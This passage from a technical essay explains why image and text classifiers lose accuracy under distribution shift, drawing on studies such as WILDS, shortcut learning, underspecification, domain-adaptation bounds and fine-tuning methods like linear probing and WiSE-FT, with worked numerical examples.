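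Locating an animal was much less sensitive to the move than identifying its species. On single pictures, a detector's average precision was about 77% at the familiar sites and 71% at the new ones. A camera takes a burst of up to five pictures each time it is triggered, and when Beery and colleagues used only the most confident detection from each burst, average precision was about 85% at both sets of sites. A burst usually contains at least one picture in which the animal is easy to see, so the detector could miss it in the others and still find it. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore propose using a general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each new region on a smaller set of local labels. They warn that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" when a network moves to another region, where some of the species are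 also new.

### Ten datasets with large losses

These studies each used one kind of picture. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets in which training and test examples come from different places, times or groups of people. The table shows scores for five of the image datasets, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | What is new in the test | Measure | Familiar context | New context |
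|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Name the genetic treatment of cells | Batch of experiments | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Find ears of wheat | Countries | Accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Name the land use | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

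These losses aren't typical of all moves, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if standard networks performed much worse after the move. They left out several others because the drop was too small.

The new pictures may simply be harder, as with the six car collections. For the cells, wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues allowed for this by testing two networks on pictures from the new context. The network in the "familiar" column had trained on some pictures from that context and the other had trained on none, so harder pictures alone can't explain the gaps of 10 to 16 points in those rows. For the animals and tumours, the "familiar" score comes from pictures taken at the old cameras and hospitals, so the new pictures may be harder.

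On the animals, the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. The F1 score of a species combines the share of its pictures that the network finds (recall) with the share of its labels for that species that are right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. If a camera records 95 deer and 5 lynxes and the network labels them all "deer", its accuracy is 95%. Its F1 is 0.97 for deer and 0 for lynxes, so its macro F1 is about 0.49, or 49 on the table's scale.

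Macro F1 fell by 16 points at the new cameras, but ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that accuracy on the same dataset didn't fall at new cameras, and suggests that the large number of training cameras may be the reason. This is plausible, since WILDS has more than 200 training cameras and the earlier study had ten. But a conservation project may care most about rare species, and a network may have become much less useful for identifying them even if its overall accuracy has barely fallen.

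Accuracy also varied between groups of new cameras. Koh and colleagues had set aside another randomly selected group for choosing training settings, and accuracy on it was 62.7%, about nine points lower than on the new cameras in the main test. Some of the difference arose because the two groups had different shares of pictures with no animal in them. A biologist who tested the network at one group of new sites would still not know its accuracy at another.

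### Tumours in slides from another hospital

The tumour dataset contains small square images taken from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the network has to decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour tissue. The slides came from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, ten slides from each. Judging by earlier research on similar slides, the main difference between hospitals was the colour of the stain that laboratories apply to make cells visible.

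Koh and colleagues trained networks from random weights on slides from three of the five hospitals. Average accuracy was 93.2% at those three, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth, which they had chosen for the test because its slides looked the most distinctive. Half of the squares showed tumours, so guessing would have scored 50%. The fourth hospital's score slightly overstates how well the networks would do at a new hospital, because the researchers used its labels to decide when to stop training.

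The first figure is probably too high as well. The test squares for the three home hospitals came from the same slides as the training squares, so some of the fall may reflect new patients and slides instead of a new hospital. Another experiment separates these effects better. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Those nine slides were as difficult as before, so about 12 points of the loss came from having no training examples from that hospital. The loss from this cause could be larger, because one slide may be too few to recover all of it.

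The ten training runs behind these averages differed only in their random choices, yet their accuracies at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Testing on labeled slides from the home hospitals couldn't identify which run would do well there. Miller and colleagues found the same when they compared many kinds of network on these slides. Testing at the fourth hospital alone would have suggested a loss of about 8 points instead of 23. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, still describes failures across hospitals and scanners as frequent.

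### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which specialists can see in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared a network with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The photographs came from the right country and the right kind of patient, but all of them were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. The test therefore couldn't measure what would happen to patients whose photographs were too poor to grade. Anyone relying on its result alone would be assuming that a clinic's photographs were as clear as those in the test.

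For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep-learning system for diabetic eye disease. The research took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. They learned this by visiting the clinics, because a collection of clear photographs leaves out most of what happens before a photograph reaches the network.

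In Thailand, however, one such system was accurate in actual use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* analysed 7,651 patients from the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. A deep-learning system assessed their photographs and recommended referrals on the spot. Judged against retina specialists' answers, its accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%.

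Some of the success may be due to how the trial handled difficult cases. It referred patients with ungradable photographs as well as those with eye disease or poor vision, 31.5% of patients in all. Regional specialists also looked at every photograph as a safety measure. A clinic that installed the same network without these arrangements would be using it in a different context. The accuracy figure may also be misleading if few of the patients had the condition.

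### Rice leaves from three collections

Plant diseases seem like an easier case, since a brown spot on a rice leaf should look much the same in any field. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) used 5,419 pictures from three collections, all from Bangladesh. He fine-tuned three convolutional networks on each collection and tested them on the other two, for a total of 18 transfers.

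The average macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.719 on new pictures from the training collection and 0.436 on another collection. The real loss is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because the tests on another collection should have been easier. They included only the classes that both collections shared (two classes in four of the six transfers and three in the other two), while the tests on the training collection included all its diseases. If the classes were equally common, random guessing would average about 0.44 over the same transfers, so the networks may have kept almost nothing they had learned.

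The direction of the move mattered too. Networks trained on the Bangladesh Rice Research Institute's field pictures scored 0.60 on a collection called RiceLeafBD, but networks trained on RiceLeafBD scored only 0.37 on the field pictures. Paul describes RiceLeafBD as studio pictures on a white background, which would explain the lower score. But the title of the dataset's publication calls it a "real-field" dataset, so this explanation is uncertain.

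Blacking out everything except the leaf raised the average transfer score by 0.066, just short of statistical significance. Stronger random distortion of the training pictures raised it by 0.070 and helped in 15 of the 18 transfers. It's unclear what made the distortion stronger, because Paul lists the same flips, rotations and colour changes for the ordinary training. Replacing the fine-tuned networks with a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features made little difference, with scores of 0.721 in the setting used for training and 0.451 elsewhere.

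This is a preprint by a single author, and classifiers for two of the collections performed weakly even when tested on the collection they were trained on, so the exact numbers are less reliable than those from the hospital and camera studies. The failure was visible only because the collections had labels for the same diseases.

### Classifiers that held up

One dataset that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS is close to the toll operator's problem. It consists of road pictures from tens of thousands of drivers, and the task is to identify which of nine things, including cars, buses and trucks, appear in each picture. Koh and colleagues trained a network on 53,277 pictures from New York and tested it on pictures from California. Average accuracy was 87.9% on new pictures from New York and 86.9% on pictures from California, a loss of only one percentage point.

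They suggest that the task was too easy to reveal much of a shift, since a network can detect a car in a picture without finding its outline or counting how many there are. They make the same point about darkness. Accuracy was 89.7% on pictures taken outside daytime, slightly higher than the 87.1% on a mixture of day and other times. Recognising tail lights may be enough to detect a car at night, whereas earlier studies found that networks got worse at night when they had to locate or outline objects. With the camera traps, performance held up for locating, so the effect probably depends on how much detail a particular task requires.

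The variety of the training pictures may also have helped. They came from many drivers' cameras, in different weather and at different hours, while the toll operator's pictures all came from one gantry. About half of the training pictures for the night test were taken outside daytime, so that network had already been trained on dark scenes. The result is not evidence that a network trained only on daytime pictures of trucks would work at night.

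A classifier can also fail badly on one of the nine yes-or-no questions while its average score barely changes. If 5% of the pictures contained a truck, a classifier that went from perfect to useless on trucks would lose only about half a point on average. The one-point loss in California is therefore good evidence about the nine categories together, but an operator who cares only about trucks would need the separate truck results.

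In a better-controlled test with text, Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013, then tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. They trained a second network on reviews from the later years and tested both on the same reviews, so easier test examples couldn't hide a larger loss. The first network did worse than the second by at most 1.1 percentage points, in 2018. The ways people praise or criticise a product apparently changed little over those years. The same kind of network sometimes lost much more when it was tested on reviews of an unfamiliar type of product.

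## Why should failure in an untested context be expected?

Some of these networks lost almost no accuracy in a new context, while others did little better than guessing. So a warning that a network will fail in an untested context could mean only that good test results in one context don't guarantee good results in another. It could also mean that some loss of accuracy is usual, or that a severe loss is likely.

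These claims need different evidence. An argument is enough to show that there is no guarantee, because we need only one possible case in which a network passes its test and then fails. To show that some loss is usual, we need results from many moves to new contexts, chosen without regard to their outcome, with labels from every new context. To show that a severe loss is likely, we need the same results and a definition of "severe", which depends on the use. A loss of five points might not matter for counting traffic but could matter a great deal for finding tumours.

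### Two rules with the same score

Suppose developers train a network to tell trucks from cars using pictures in which every truck is at a loading dock and every car is on a street. The rule "this shape means truck" fits all the pictures, but so does "a dock means truck". Both rules score 100% on a held-out test set of any size from the same source.

The operator then installs the network at a site where all the vehicles are on streets and 300 out of 1,000 are trucks. The shape rule is still right every time. The dock rule labels every vehicle "car", so it misses all 300 trucks and has an accuracy of 70%. At a site with trucks on the streets and cars at the docks, the dock rule would be wrong every time.

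A few exceptions in the source wouldn't help much. If half of the pictures showed trucks and one truck in 100 stood on a street, the dock rule would score 99.5%. In a test of 200 pictures it would make about one mistake, which the developers would probably ignore.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general point. Suppose some kind of picture never occurs in the source but does occur in the new context, as trucks on streets do here. Two tasks can then have the same labels for every source picture and opposite labels for the new ones. "Is this a truck?" and "Is this vehicle at a dock?" are two such tasks. Any training method that has only the source data, however good the method is, must produce the same classifier for both. Its answer for any truck on a street is right for one task and wrong for the other. Its error rates on street trucks for the two tasks therefore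 add up to 100%, so it gets at least half of these trucks wrong for at least one of the tasks.

The proof allows any labels for the new pictures, which is more pessimistic than most real cases. We know that a truck is still a truck when it leaves the dock, and a pretrained backbone may have features that help a network recognize it. But this knowledge comes from outside the test, so even a high test score can't by itself guarantee that the network will classify trucks on streets correctly.

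### Why training may settle on the dock

The proof doesn't establish which rule a network will learn. The dock is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other contexts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate a shortcut by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere.

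At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures. A network could have used the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would normally use the shape, but nothing in the data favours it.

Geirhos and colleagues trace the outcome to the network's design, its training data, the measure of error and the way training changes the weights. The design mattered in this experiment because every unit in the network's first layer had a separate weight for each pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network responds to a pattern wherever it occurs, so it couldn't have taken this shortcut. It could still use a dock as a sign of a truck, because a dock is also a pattern.

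Training with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, slows a network's learning of a second rule once it has a good one. In each training step, the push on the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to that class. With two classes, *p* starts at about 0.5. If the network first learns to recognize docks, and this alone raises *p* to 0.99, then 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the push becomes 50 times weaker. Even if the truck's shape predicts the label perfectly, the network now has very little error left to reduce by learning it.

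A network might learn to recognise the dock before the truck because training by small steps down the gradient tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, according to research that Geirhos and colleagues cite. A dock may well be simpler to recognise than a truck, since it looks much the same in every picture, while trucks differ in size, colour and angle. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. This is hard to test because we often have no measure of how easy a rule is apart from whether networks learn it. They acknowledge that researchers still poorly understand how design and training interact.

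More data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut, because the connection it relies on usually has a cause. Cows are mostly on grass because they eat it, and trucks are often at docks because they load there, so more pictures from the same source would contain the same connection. Changing the training pictures to break the connection can work. For example, networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to rely on surface texture, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Researchers have reduced this tendency by changing the training pictures. The truck developers could likewise add pictures of trucks on streets and cars at docks, provided they have noticed the problem.

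### Equal scores, different networks

A network can also learn a shortcut because the shortcut improves its score. If blur hid the shape of some trucks, a network that also used the dock would make fewer mistakes on the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was useful evidence in the training pictures, but it would be missing if the network had to help make the diagnosis.

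In the loading-dock example, though, using the dock brings no advantage. The shape rule scores just as well, and the developers could have got either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different networks that score about equally well on held-out data from the source. A head with two features shows how this happens. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the picture contains a dock and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the vehicle is shaped like a truck and 0 otherwise. The head answers "truck" when

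*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

Suppose *θ* is 2. Weights of 3 and 1 label every training picture correctly, because a truck at a dock gets 4 and a car on a street gets 0. Weights of 1 and 3 give the same totals for these pictures. But a truck on a street gets 1 with weights of 3 and 1, so the classifier labels it "car", and 3 with weights of 1 and 3, so the classifier labels it "truck". The random numbers at the start of training could decide which weights the developers end up with.

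The problem also occurs in models other than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic with a standard model in which early cases grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person is infectious. Early cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well. But in the model, 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

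D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same design, data and settings, varying only the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger pretrained network, BiT, varying only the random choices and starting values used in fine-tuning. They then gave all the copies stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. One test used ObjectNet, the set of deliberately difficult photographs, and the others used ImageNet's own test pictures with heavy artificial damage. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

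| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test. Their scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures for ResNet-50, and on pictures with changed contrast for BiT. A copy's ImageNet score did not clearly predict its score on the damaged pictures. It predicted the ObjectNet score slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 (not clearly different from zero) and 0.47 for BiT. Two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Part of that increase is expected, because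 networks that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

The table also shows that these random choices explain little of the loss. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' scores by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. All 50 did badly, and picking the best one would have recovered only a small part of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that equal test scores don't imply equal behaviour elsewhere, but much weaker evidence of how large a loss to expect, particularly because the damage was artificial and set to the highest level.

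D'Amour and colleagues found smaller but more realistic differences in medicine. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test, by more than chance would easily explain, even though only 287 photographs came from the new camera. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual rate of disease about equally closely, but their calibration differed markedly on the new camera. A similar test of ten skin-condition networks was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but only one of the four types examined showed more variation than chance would easily produce.

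How much a network relies on a shortcut can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every copy's scores correlated well with human judgments, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each copy rated sentences about professions, such as "a doctor is walking", as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. All the copies had learned from the same texts, so differences in training data can't explain why some relied on the stereotype so much more than others.

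### A limit on the loss

If we know something about how two contexts are related, we can sometimes limit the loss. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier *h* that chooses between two classes, they prove that

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + *λ*

The divergence *d* depends on the set of rules that the training method could have produced. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate on source pictures and at some rate on target pictures. Half of *d* is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of rules, so it lies between 0 and 1. The term *λ* is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the set achieves.

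The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the rule with the lowest total error across the two contexts. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus *λ*, where *λ* is the sum of *h*\*'s errors in the two contexts.

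Suppose a truck network has a source error of 0.05, half the divergence is 0.15 and *λ* is 0.02. The target error is at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22, so the network is right for at least 78% of the new pictures. If half the divergence were 0.43, the limit would be 0.50, the error rate expected from a coin toss. If it were 0.93, the limit would be 1, and the bound would be vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

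*λ* matters when the meaning of the labels changes. Suppose pickups are 10% of the traffic and the toll authority moves them to the truck toll. The pictures stay the same, so the divergence is zero. But any rule must be wrong about each pickup either before or after the change, so *λ* is at least 0.10. Making the two sets of pictures more alike can't remove this part of the error.

The bound is an upper limit, so it can't predict that a network will fail. In the loading-dock example, suppose training can produce only the dock rule or the shape rule. The two rules give the same answers on all source pictures but different answers for every truck at the new site, where trucks are 30% of the vehicles. Half the divergence is therefore 0.30. Both rules have zero source error, and *λ* is also zero because the shape rule works in both places. The bound therefore limits each rule's error at the new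 site to 0.30, although the actual error is 0.30 for the dock rule and zero for the shape rule.

For flexible networks, the bound is often vacuous. Suppose training could produce both a rule that labels only pictures from one hospital "yes" and a rule that labels every picture "no". These rules disagree on nearly every picture from that hospital and on almost none from the other, so half the divergence is close to 1. This was true of the chest X-rays, since a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the pneumonia networks' AUC fell only moderately, by 0.055 in one direction and 0.085 in the other.

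Calculating the bound from real data is also difficult. The divergence doesn't require labels, but estimating it from a sample adds a further term to the bound:

4√((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of unlabelled pictures from each context, *δ* is the accepted risk that the estimate is misleading, and *v* measures how flexible the set of rules is. For a two-class linear head on the 2,048 features of a frozen ResNet-50, *v* is 2,049. With 100,000 pictures from each road and a risk of 5%, this term alone is about 2.8. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 100 million pictures from each road. *λ* can't be calculated without labels from the new context, so people who use the bound generally have to assume it is small.

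### How usual are losses, and how severe?

The arguments so far support only the claim that a classifier isn't guaranteed to work in an untested context. One could object to stronger claims because many networks carry over well. For example, the road classifier lost one point between New York and California. Also, in many of the studies that found large losses, researchers started with contexts they expected to be difficult, and Koh and colleagues kept a dataset in their benchmark only if the loss was large.

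Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, come closer to an unselected sample, though with text instead of pictures. They took seven tasks, divided the texts for each into five or six domains, such as reviews of books and reviews of appliances, and trained and tested networks on every combination. This gave more than 14,000 results, but these cover only about 180 different moves from one domain to another, because the same moves recur with different models and settings.

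Training on every domain also let them measure the loss in two ways. The source drop compares a network's score in the new domain with its score in the original domain, where it was trained. The target drop compares its score in the new domain with that of a network trained there. Suppose a network scores 90 in its original domain and 75 in the new one, while a network trained on the new domain scores 80 there. The source drop is 15 points, but the target drop is only 5, because the other 10 points come from harder texts. If the network trained on the new domain scored only 70, the target drop would be −5, and by this measure the transfer would have done no harm.

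The table shows results for two large fine-tuned networks, RoBERTa for the first four tasks and T5 for the rest. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns give the largest drop in any single move.

| Task | Average at home | Average elsewhere | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a review is positive | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Judge whether one sentence implies another | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
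| Find opinions on particular features of a product or service | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Answer questions | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Write questions | 77.4 | 77.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Summarize posts | 62.4 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Write titles for reviews | 66.5 | 65.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

The average score fell in every task, and in most tasks more than half of the fine-tuned networks' moves lowered the score by both measures. This supports the claim that some loss is usual, at least for text, but not that a severe loss is likely whatever the task. If "severe" means more than 10 points, only two of the seven tasks had any severe moves with these networks. In one of them, finding opinions on particular features, the average loss was 24 points, so a severe loss was to be expected there. Calderon and colleagues conclude that every task has some severe moves, which seems too strong for the question-writing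 task, where the largest target drop was 1.2 points.

They also argue that researchers exaggerate the problem by reporting only source drops, which are often large because the new examples are harder. This criticism is fair if we want to know whether a network has learned something general, but an operator has to deal with the extra mistakes whatever their cause.

The image studies include no comparable sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of moves lead to a loss of 10 or 20 points, and therefore how likely a severe loss is for a truck network on a second motorway.

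Another objection is that losses are often gradual and regular. In many benchmarks, plotting networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data gives a straight line. If a network gets only slightly worse as conditions change, an operator might reasonably accept some untested changes. But the line comes from many networks facing the same change, while the operator has one network and wants to know which changes are safe. When Calderon and colleagues compared different changes for the same network, its score on its original domain was a poor guide to its score on a new one. For fine-tuned networks, the average rank correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.31, depending on the task. The score of a network trained on the new domain was usually a much better guide, but training one requires labels from that domain.

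Measuring how much the new texts differed from the training texts only sometimes helped predict the target drop. Calderon and colleagues used a simpler measure of divergence than Ben-David's, based on how often each word occurs. For fine-tuned networks, its correlation with the target drop was 0.73 for judging reviews but only 0.02 for answering questions.

A gradual fall in average accuracy can also hide complete failure on one kind of picture. If a tenth of the trucks at a new site are on streets, the dock rule misses a tenth of the trucks, and if half are on streets, it misses half. Accuracy falls smoothly as the share of trucks on streets rises, even though the network misses every truck that isn't at a dock.

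The last objection is that few contexts may be new to a network trained on enough varied pictures. This would weaken Zhao's proof, which depends on a kind of picture absent from training. Zhao agrees that broad pretraining makes many contexts more familiar, but points out that outsiders usually can't tell what the training collection covered. The developers also have to fit the network to their own labels. Even if the backbone has excellent features for both trucks and docks, a new head trained only on trucks at docks and cars on streets could end up with weights of 3 and 1 instead of 1 and 3.

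## Do larger pretrained networks and careful fine-tuning remove the problem?

Larger pretrained networks usually do better in new contexts. On ObjectNet, for example, BiT was about twice as accurate as the smaller ResNet-50. But a larger backbone does not remove the need to test the truck network on the second motorway, because the developers still have to fit the backbone to truck labels from a single gantry, and this step can undo part of the benefit.

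### What fine-tuning costs elsewhere

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts. In one, they trained networks on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the training pictures of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test pictures showed brown bears and polar bears. They chose the training settings using in-distribution pictures, as a developer with no labels from the new context would have to. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

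| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing on familiar data but about 7 points lower on shifted data. A developer choosing between them using only the held-out test set would usually have picked the method that did worse on shifted data.

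The size of the loss varied a great deal. With the sketches, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on the other kinds of picture and linear probing 79.7%. Full fine-tuning was also worse on new sketches, so it didn't trade accuracy on other pictures for accuracy on sketches. On satellite pictures, with networks trained on North America and tested on Africa and Europe, full fine-tuning scored 32.0% and linear probing 36.6%. Full fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten shifts, the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals. An operator who assumes that two roads are alike therefore has a reason to choose full fine-tuning, but may lose more accuracy than with linear probing if the assumption is wrong.

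The same can happen with text. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that linear probing did better than fine-tuning at adapting GPT-2, an early language model, to classify messages as positive or negative when the test messages differed from the training messages.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs. The head learns to fit the changed features, so it no longer fits the features of the other inputs.

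A network with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose the correct output is *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The backbone produces one feature, 0.8*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂, and the head multiplies it by a number *v*. The pretrained feature uses both inputs in nearly the right proportion. However, *x*₂ is zero in all the target training examples, perhaps because it measures something that cameras record only at night.

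Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and adjusts *v* until the network fits the training examples. This requires 0.8*v* = 1, so *v* is 1.25. The network's overall weights are then 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 and 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Because adjusting *v* scales both weights together, the second weight has come close to its true value even though *x*₂ never varied in training.

Fine-tuning also changes the feature. Call its weights *b*₁ and *b*₂, and let *v* start at zero. The gradient for *b*₂ is proportional to *x*₂, which is always zero, so *b*₂ stays at 0.6. Meanwhile *v* and *b*₁ both grow until their product is 1. Each step changes *v* in proportion to *b*₁ and *b*₁ in proportion to *v*, so if the steps are very small, the following quantity keeps its starting value:

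*b*₁² − *v*² = 0.8² − 0² = 0.64

Together with *vb*₁ = 1, this gives *v* ≈ 0.854 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.17. The second weight of the whole network is 0.854 × 0.6 ≈ 0.51, so fine-tuning ends at (1, 0.51).

Both networks are perfect on data like the training data. But for the input (0, 1), where the correct output is 1, linear probing gives 0.75 and fine-tuning gives 0.51. Stopping the fine-tuning early wouldn't help, because the second weight is always 0.6*v*, and *v* only rises from 0 to 0.854.

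Which method does better depends on how good the pretrained feature is. If the feature had used both inputs equally, linear probing would have reached the correct weights, (1, 1), and fine-tuning only about (1, 0.62). If the second weight had had the wrong sign after pretraining, making the feature 0.8*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂, linear probing would have ended at (1, −0.75) and fine-tuning slightly closer to the correct weights, at (1, −0.51).

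Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two layers and no operation between them. Under mild conditions, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the error of linear probing on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. Their experiments on more complicated, practical networks roughly fit the theory. Full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy in the new contexts, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, even when the researchers used labels from those contexts to decide when to stop training. On one set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar kinds moved more, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small, so distortion may not be the whole explanation.

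The theory also supports training the head alone before fine-tuning everything. In the example, linear probing removes all the error on the training data, so the gradients are zero and fine-tuning leaves the weights at (1, 0.75). In a practical network the backbone still has some error to reduce, but it needs to change much less if the head already works reasonably well. On the animal pictures, the features moved less than a tenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. The two-step method had the best averages on both familiar and shifted data and takes little extra computing, so developers have few reasons not to use it. It still doesn't make the new context safe, since accuracy on the animal pictures fell from 97.8% on the familiar kinds to 82.6% on the unfamiliar ones.

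### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Networks such as CLIP can classify pictures with phrases before anyone fine-tunes them, so developers can also mix the network they started with and the one they ended with. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, do this by averaging every weight, a method they call WiSE-FT:

averaged weight = (1 − *α*) × original weight + *α* × fine-tuned weight

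If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.60 and *α* is 0.5, the averaged weight is 0.50. The lists of numbers for the class phrases serve as the weights of the original head. The result is a single network the same size as the original and fine-tuned networks, so it runs as fast as either.

If two networks start from different random weights, averaging their trained weights normally produces a network that does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network started from the original one, and networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights remain accurate, though researchers don't fully understand why.

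The table shows results for a large CLIP network, in per cent. The five shifted test sets are the rebuilt ImageNet test, ObjectNet, sketches, artworks, and photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

| Network | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with phrases | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| New head on the frozen backbone | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of original and fully fine-tuned, *α* = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

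Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. Averaging recovered all of that and added another 3.5 points, and it also slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

The reason is easiest to see when only the head has changed, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two networks' class scores. Suppose a picture shows a truck on a street, and the original network gives "truck" a score of 6 and "car" a score of 2. The fine-tuned network has learned to associate trucks with docks, so it gives "truck" 3 and "car" 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the answer is "truck", because the original network's lead of 4 is larger than the fine-tuned network's lead of 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original network's leads were generally larger on shifted pictures, while the fine-tuned network's were larger on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

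Without averaging, the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings that a developer has no good way to choose. Two learning rates gave a smaller CLIP network ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracies on shifted pictures up to 8 points apart. A developer could hardly tell two such networks apart using a validation set from the first motorway.

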